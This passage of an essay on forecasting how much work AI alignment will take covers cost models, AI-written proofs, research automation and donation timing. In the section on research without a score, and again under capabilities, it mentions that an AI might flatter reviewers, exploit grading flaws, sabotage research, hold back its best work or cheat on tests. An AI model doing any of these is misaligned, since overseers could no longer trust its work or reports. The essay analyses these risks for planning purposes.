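The table leaves out the time people spent building the tests and closing loopholes. If that took half a person-year, it cost $150,000, more than seven times as much as everything in the right-hand column. Later projects can reuse the tests, which Wen and colleagues have released, so the cost per project depends on how many projects use them.

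In Cotton-Barratt's model, D can be measured in any unit of resources. When people do all the work at a steady wage, the choice of unit hardly matters, because one can convert person-years into dollars and back. When AI agents share the work, many combinations of human and machine time could solve the same problem, so D is a single number only if the price of each is fixed.

A stable exchange rate between agent-hours and person-hours would solve this. In the four August cases, the rate was close to one to one. But for a question that nobody can score, an extra thousand agent-hours might not replace one hour of a good researcher's time. A funder who applied the August rate to all of alignment would be assuming that all of it resembles the ten failures.

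### VP ≠ VNP

A larger example comes from mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with n rows, the full formula for each has n! terms, or more than three million when n is 10. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it has no comparable shortcut.

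VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture behind one of the labels on Olah's scale, but proving it does not settle P ≠ NP. VP and VNP concern calculations that use addition and multiplication, while P and NP concern everything a computer can do, including manipulating the individual digits of a number. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 blog post, discusses whether an AI-generated proof of P ≠ NP might be near.

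Suppose that in late 2025 somebody had used Cotton-Barratt's box to forecast the work needed to prove VP ≠ VNP. Say people had already put in 1,000 person-years, the upper limit was 1,000,000, and 50 people were still working on it. The chance of a proof within the next year would have been

ln(1,050/1,000) / ln(1,000,000/1,000) ≈ 0.7%

and the median forecast would have been more than 600 years away.

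Without AI, the proof could well have taken another 30,000 person-years, as forecast. But the forecast was wrong about when the problem would be solved and what that would cost, because person-years were no longer the main input. A wider box would not have helped much, since it would still have counted only human work.

An announcement by OpenAI gives some idea of how much agent time research can take. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said on a press call that an internal model had proved that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time, but the company had not published the proof. OpenAI said the work began on September 1, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, and cost millions of dollars. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent.

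Proofs suit AI especially well because a computer can check them. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean. People still have to work to understand the result, though. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, has a grant to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check, and Claude did it in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that the constraint has moved from writing proofs to reading them. Buzzard's grant also requires him to produce a document that helps people explore the modern proof.

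### Research without a score

No program can confirm a superintelligence's alignment the way Lean confirms a proof. How much agents reduce the total cost therefore depends on how much alignment research people can score automatically and how long they need to check the rest.

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith sorts the work by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, which includes both of Anthropic's experiments, a single measurement shows whether an idea worked. Most experimental research is more like ordinary science, where people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He calls the rest "conceptual" research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new threats and judging whether an overall safety plan makes sense.

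He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Their record on conceptual questions is much weaker, as long-running disagreements in philosophy suggest. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good, so it is unclear whose judgment an AI should learn to satisfy.

Checking may also take longer when the author is an AI. Carlsmith points out that people reading a colleague's paper usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may have no such evidence about an AI, which could be flattering them or exploiting a flaw in how they grade its work. They would then need to read the same paper more closely.

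Suppose that agents take over a program in which 60 percent of the work has an automatic score. People still spend 1 percent of the original time on that part, and half of the original time checking the other 40 percent. The human work falls to

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 20.6%

of what it was. Nearly all of that is checking work that has no score, so even free agents would leave the person-year total where it is. If only 10 percent of the work lacked a score, the figure would be 5.9 percent.

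Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect this checking to get harder, because agents that pursue only a higher score may eventually find methods that nobody can understand.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using large amounts of it to improve the tools for checking everything else. For instance, agents could run thousands of experiments on methods that help people supervise AI, or study how a model's internal workings relate to its behavior. He thinks people could probably build an AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that cannot be tested. If he is right, the hardest checking can wait until better tools exist. If those advances must come first, people will have to do or check that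 work with the tools they have now.

Several other things could go wrong. An AI might deliberately sabotage the research or hold back its best work. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research to train on. Companies might not put enough effort into making agents good at alignment research, or might not give them enough compute. Carlsmith also considers it a serious possibility that the agents work well but do not have enough time.

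He used to judge how hard alignment is by how hard it would be for people to do alone, and now thinks that was the wrong way to judge it. A forecaster who agrees with him has to predict both how hard the problem is and what AI will be able to contribute.

### The same help for capabilities

The AI that makes alignment research cheaper also speeds up work on making models more capable. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the rate of progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had risen by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

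METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from using AI, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up. The index may exaggerate because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked giving others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

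The figures for individual productivity are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own output at about 12 times what it would be without AI, though METR considers these polls very weak evidence. The company earlier reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Dividing a forecast of the total cost by eight or 12 would probably make it far too optimistic.

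If the goal is to align the first AI of a given capability, faster progress leaves the amount of work the same but allows less time for it. If the goal is to align whatever systems companies are running in 2030, faster progress will make those systems more capable, and aligning them may take more work.

For example, suppose alignment needs 9,000 person-years and the deadline is six years away, so the field has to supply 1,500 a year. AI then triples what each researcher gets done, which reduces the total to 3,000. But it also doubles the speed of AI progress, leaving only three years, and the systems that arrive are capable enough to need twice the work. The field now has to supply 6,000 person-years in three years, or 2,000 a year, so it needs a third more researchers even though the total has fallen by a third.

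Chen and colleagues worry that AI will help capabilities research more than alignment research, because feedback on capabilities is easier to obtain. Carlsmith partly disagrees, because models that cheat on tests or tell people what they want to hear should slow capabilities research too. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve these problems, which would help alignment. He still thinks the conceptual part of alignment is unusually hard to evaluate, and that developers may need to hold back capabilities even after the agents work well.

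## Dickens's spending model and the single distribution

A funder has to decide what to spend this year without knowing what alignment will cost or when AGI will arrive. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Michael Dickens (2021) built a model to check the common intuition that funders should spend faster if AGI is coming soon. In the model, the cost of making AGI safe is a single unknown number.

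In Dickens's model, all AI safety donors act as one and start with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade, they spend part of it on research and invest the rest. If they have spent enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone survives and the donors can use the remaining money for other things. Otherwise, everyone dies. The best spending schedule maximizes expected welfare, where welfare is the logarithm of the remaining capital if people survive and zero if they don't.

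The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the return on investments, and a median and a standard deviation for both the research spending required and the date of AGI. Both unknowns are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Dickens chose this shape because it allows the median to be wrong by a factor of ten but makes much larger errors very unlikely. He calculates that a 50 percent chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95 percent chance within 300 imply a 99.995 percent chance by the year 5000, but his figures give about 99.95 percent.

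The log-normal makes it just as unlikely that alignment requires an extreme amount of work. If the median is 10,000 person-years and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the chance that the total required is above 100 million is only 0.006 percent after 10,000 person-years without success. Under the Pareto version of Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance was 14 percent.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending schedule |
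|---|---|
| Ten years away | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% a year within a few decades of the median |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Spending at these rates doesn't necessarily shrink the fund. If investments return 5 percent a year after inflation, donors who spend 30 percent of their capital at the start of a decade end it with 0.7 × 1.05^10, or 1.14, times their original capital.

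One reader, William Kiely, objected to giving the leftover money any value. He argued that a friendly AGI would presumably secure an enormously good future, so donors should maximize the chance of getting one. An earlier version of the model had donors do this, and they spent far more, sometimes their whole budget just before the riskiest decade. Dickens changed it because donors with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety. Both versions support spending faster when AGI is near, but the 3 and 5 percent figures depend on the change. Donors who value leftover money will accept a slightly higher chance of extinction to keep more of it, so the welfare formula determines the acceptable risk, even though no one chose that level.

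### Cost and date as independent draws

Dickens lists the model's assumptions, including every implicit one he could think of in five minutes. He assumes, for example, that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale, and that they ignore everything after the next two centuries. The list doesn't include any assumption about whether the cost of solving alignment depends on when AGI arrives. But none of the six inputs links cost to arrival date, so the model must draw them independently, which gives an AGI that arrives in ten years the same chance of being cheap to align as one that arrives in a hundred.

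Independence follows naturally if money turns into research instantly, because spending faster then adds no cost. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* disputes this premise for grant-making, arguing that funders need calendar time to move from small sums to huge ones and to learn which of their earlier grants worked.

The assumption matters even more for labor. In reply to a reader, Dickens tried treating researchers as the scarce resource, with a field that has 1 percent of the labor it needs and can grow by 20 percent a year through recruitment. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the field's best plan is to do nothing but recruit until then. It would have enough people after about 25 years, but they would start the research only around the time AGI was due. That would be hopeless if any of the work were serial in Soares's sense.

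A numerical example shows what independence can hide. Take a log-normal cost with a median of 10,000 person-years and a standard deviation of one power of ten. The chance that a budget of 30,000 is enough is

Φ(log₁₀(30,000/10,000)) = Φ(0.48) ≈ 68%

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Now halve the time available, and suppose that this multiplies the cost by 5, as it does in the research-stock equation with Cook's guess for diminishing returns.

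| | Full time | Half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Median cost in person-years | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance that 30,000 is enough | 68% | 41% |
| Budget needed for a 68% chance | 30,000 | 150,000 |

If the two deadlines are equally likely, a single distribution for the cost gives a 55 percent chance of success whichever deadline applies, which is too low for the late deadline and too high for the early one.

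Assuming that deadline and cost are independent may still give about the right overall chance of success. Suppose the field can do 10,000 person-years of work by the early deadline and 30,000 by the late one. With independent draws, its chance of success is 37 percent at the early deadline and 55 percent at the late one, for an average of 46 percent. With the link between deadline and cost, the chances are 24 and 68 percent, and the average is still 46 percent. The assumption therefore makes no difference to somebody who only wants to know how worried to be, but somebody deciding which deadline to prepare for would see a gap of 18 percentage points between them instead of 44.

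An early deadline could also come with a lower cost. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research and development is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower on the later dates, because more people will have worked on the problem, society will know more, and AI will probably improve more slowly once it automates its own development. But it also acknowledges that the current paradigm may be unusually safe, much as Dearnaley argues, and that an early superintelligence would probably come from it. If that safety halved the cost at the early deadline, the median in the example would be 25,000 and the chance of success would be 53 percent instead of 41. The chance of success would still be lower than at the later deadline, but the gap would be much smaller.

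### One word for two problems

A single distribution can also combine the costs of different things. Suppose half of the people in a survey take "solving alignment" to mean making the next few generations of AI assistants reliable, and their median cost is 10,000 person-years. The other half take it to mean aligning a superintelligence with very little risk, and their median is 1,000,000 person-years. Each group's distribution has a standard deviation of one power of ten. The survey's organizer averages the two distributions.

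| | Easy specification | Demanding specification | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost in person-years | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that 100,000 is enough | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Variance on the log scale | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A budget of 100,000 person-years is probably enough for the easy specification and probably too small for the demanding one, so the mixture's 50 percent chance that it is enough doesn't describe either specification.

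The variance of a mixture is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means. On the log scale, the group means are 4 and 6, each one unit from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between them is 1. Adding the average within-group variance of 1 gives a total of 2. Half of the variance therefore exists because nobody specified what the estimate is for. A clearer survey question would remove that half immediately, whereas alignment research cannot reduce it.

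The funder can't improve the real odds by choosing the easy specification, because the 84 percent is the chance of getting reliable assistants, which may do little for anyone worried about superintelligence.

### The case for one distribution

If other people will decide which specification applies, and the funder has to commit the money first, 50 percent is the right answer. The chance that a budget z is enough is the weighted average

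P(C ≤ z) = w₁P₁(C ≤ z) + w₂P₂(C ≤ z)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the two specifications. A funder who believes the numbers on the right has to accept the one on the left.

A funder often needs only this average to compare alignment with another use of the money, such as preventing pandemics. Doubling the budget from 100,000 to 200,000 person-years adds 6 percentage points to the chance of success under the easy specification and 8 under the demanding one, so the funder can expect a gain of about 7.

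Dickens averages in this way to decide how fast to give away his savings. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), he assumes that his money will stop mattering once AI transforms the world, and that he wants to give equal amounts each year until then. He would give 20 percent a year if he knew he had five years, and 10 percent if he knew he had ten. With even odds of each, he would apply each plan to half the money, giving 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent. With a full distribution and a median of seven years, he would start at around 20 percent.

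That is four times the highest rate in his 2021 model. The newer model gives no value to leftover money, much as Kiely had suggested, and does not include the cost of alignment. Averaging over the date makes sense for Dickens because a private donor can't change the date.

The weights don't always have to be precise. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, combined one forecast for AGI with a median of 2027 and another with a median of 2039. Someone whose confidence in the earlier forecast moved from 40 to 60 percent would gain very little by changing their spending plan. If they moved from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other, changing the plan to match would raise Cook's measure of success by 20 to 40 percent. Cook averaged only over dates, and ran separate calculations for an easy, a medium and a hard problem,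 in which AGI would have had a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022.

Forethought gives a reason to keep even the dates separate. It recommends that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on the earliest scenarios, and that funders who want to prevent AI takeover focus on dates closer to 2035. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, because new organizations and researchers take time to develop. A researcher and a funder may therefore need different parts of the distribution even if they agree about every probability.

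### Setting the deadline and the risk

Averaging goes wrong when the planner controls one of the conditions. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A patient may be very unsure how the operation will go, but it would be odd for them to estimate the probability that they will agree to it this month and then plan around the average.

In the example with two deadlines, suppose the early deadline applies unless the planner pays for a delay that doubles the time available. The delay costs as much as 10,000 person-years of research, or a third of the budget.

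| | Keep the full 30,000 for research | Spend 10,000 on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, with the deadline that each choice leads to | 41% | 62% |
| Chance of success, averaged over both deadlines | 55% | 48% |

The delay takes money away from research, but it also changes which distribution applies, and so raises the chance of success from 41 to 62 percent. A planner using the averaged distribution would see only the loss of research money and would reject the delay.

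Whether the deadline is a choice depends on who is planning. A small donor has to take it as given. Amodei can move the start of Anthropic's next pretraining run, though his competitors limit how much difference that makes. Governments that agreed on a pause could move the deadline much further. A planner should make a separate distribution for each option they have, and average only over what they can't control.

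Setting a date also means considering risks outside alignment. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence gives people more time for alignment but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence could reduce, such as synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined.

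For the same reason, the acceptable risk is partly a choice. A company that has not decided between a 10 percent and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe could average the costs of meeting the two standards, but that budget might be far too large for the 10 percent standard and too small for the 0.1 percent one. Forecasters outside the company can reasonably average over the standards it might choose, but the company has to pick one. Anyone who would bear the risk has good reason to want a say in that choice.

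### Doublings of effort

Some estimates avoid a total cost altogether by assuming that each doubling of effort removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. Effort here is all the work done since the field began, adjusted for researchers' skill as in Cook and Corlouer's research stock. If the risk starts at r₀ and each doubling removes a fraction k, the risk after n doublings is

r = r₀(1 − k)^n

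Hazem (2026) used this method in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* to estimate the value of a career in the field. A forum commenter suggested that k might be 5 to 10 percent. Hazem chose 5 percent as the default and 3 percent as a very skeptical alternative, but admitted that these numbers are made up because nobody has measured k.

| Risk removed by each doubling | Risk removed by ten times the effort | Effort needed to halve the risk |
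|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 7 million times as much |
| 5% | 16% | 12,000 times as much |
| 10% | 30% | 96 times as much |

The method suits a funder who wants to know what a little more work would achieve. It doesn't require a point at which alignment counts as solved, and the first doubling of effort removes the percentage of risk in the left column regardless of what happens at very high levels of effort. But it is a poor way to calculate a total, since changing k from 10 to 5 percent multiplies the effort needed to halve the risk by more than a hundred. k presumably also depends on the capability level, the paradigm and the deadline, so using one k for all of them repeats the problem of using one distribution for the cost.

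More effort might raise the risk. Dickens commented that much past safety research may have done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Yudkowsky commented that the whole difficulty is making sure one's effect is positive. Hazem suggested a 90 percent chance that every doubling lowers the risk by a tenth and a 10 percent chance that every doubling raises it by a tenth. If the risk starts at 20 percent, ten doublings would then bring the expected risk down to 11.5 percent, compared with 7 percent if safety work always helped.

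### Alignment as a single event

Other models treat alignment as something that happens on a particular date. A modeler with experience in health economics entered one in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. In it, the outcome depends on whether alignment, an AI catastrophe, or another disaster such as nuclear war comes first.

The modeler surveyed people interested in AI risk. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. By the medians alone, alignment would always come slightly too late. But when the modeler simulated thousands of races with dates drawn from the answers, the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. In some races alignment came first, and in others another disaster did. This is a good argument for using a distribution, even one as rough as a set of survey answers,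 instead of a point estimate.

The result still depends on what counts as alignment. In the main version, solving it reduces the risk from out-of-control AI to zero in one step. The modeler later thought this too strict, since people might be satisfied with a known and tolerable risk. In another version, people could also succeed by inventing a reliable way to test whether an AI is aligned before exposing it to any high-risk situation. This change moved a large share of outcomes from catastrophe to success. The modeler also didn't know whether time, money or expertise limits progress, so the dates cannot be converted into a cost.

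### Rewriting an estimate

Dearnaley's middle figures imply that alignment will take about 100,000 person-years, of which people have done 10,000. A funder can't do much with the statement "alignment will take 100,000 person-years" by itself. To be usable, an estimate must state at least:

- the unit, which work counts, and whether the figure is a total or what is still needed
- the capability level and the training paradigm
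- the deadline and the acceptable risk, and whether the planner can change them
- how much of the work AI will do
- a range, with the probability that the cost falls inside it

Here is the same estimate with those details filled in:

> From March 2026, people will need to do about 90,000 more person-years of alignment work, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 20,000 and 400,000. This counts everyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety, in proportion to that time. The goal is to align an early superintelligence, built on a language model, by March 2040 with at most a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The funder cannot change the date or the risk limit. AI systems will help with the detailed work under close human supervision.

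Dearnaley supplied the count, the kind of system and the role of AI. He gave no deadline, numerical risk limit or range for the total, so those three are placeholders. With the deadline written down, readers who expect superintelligence by March 2033 can see that the estimate allows twice as much time as they expect to have. If halving the time multiplies the work by 5, they should plan for about 450,000 person-years.
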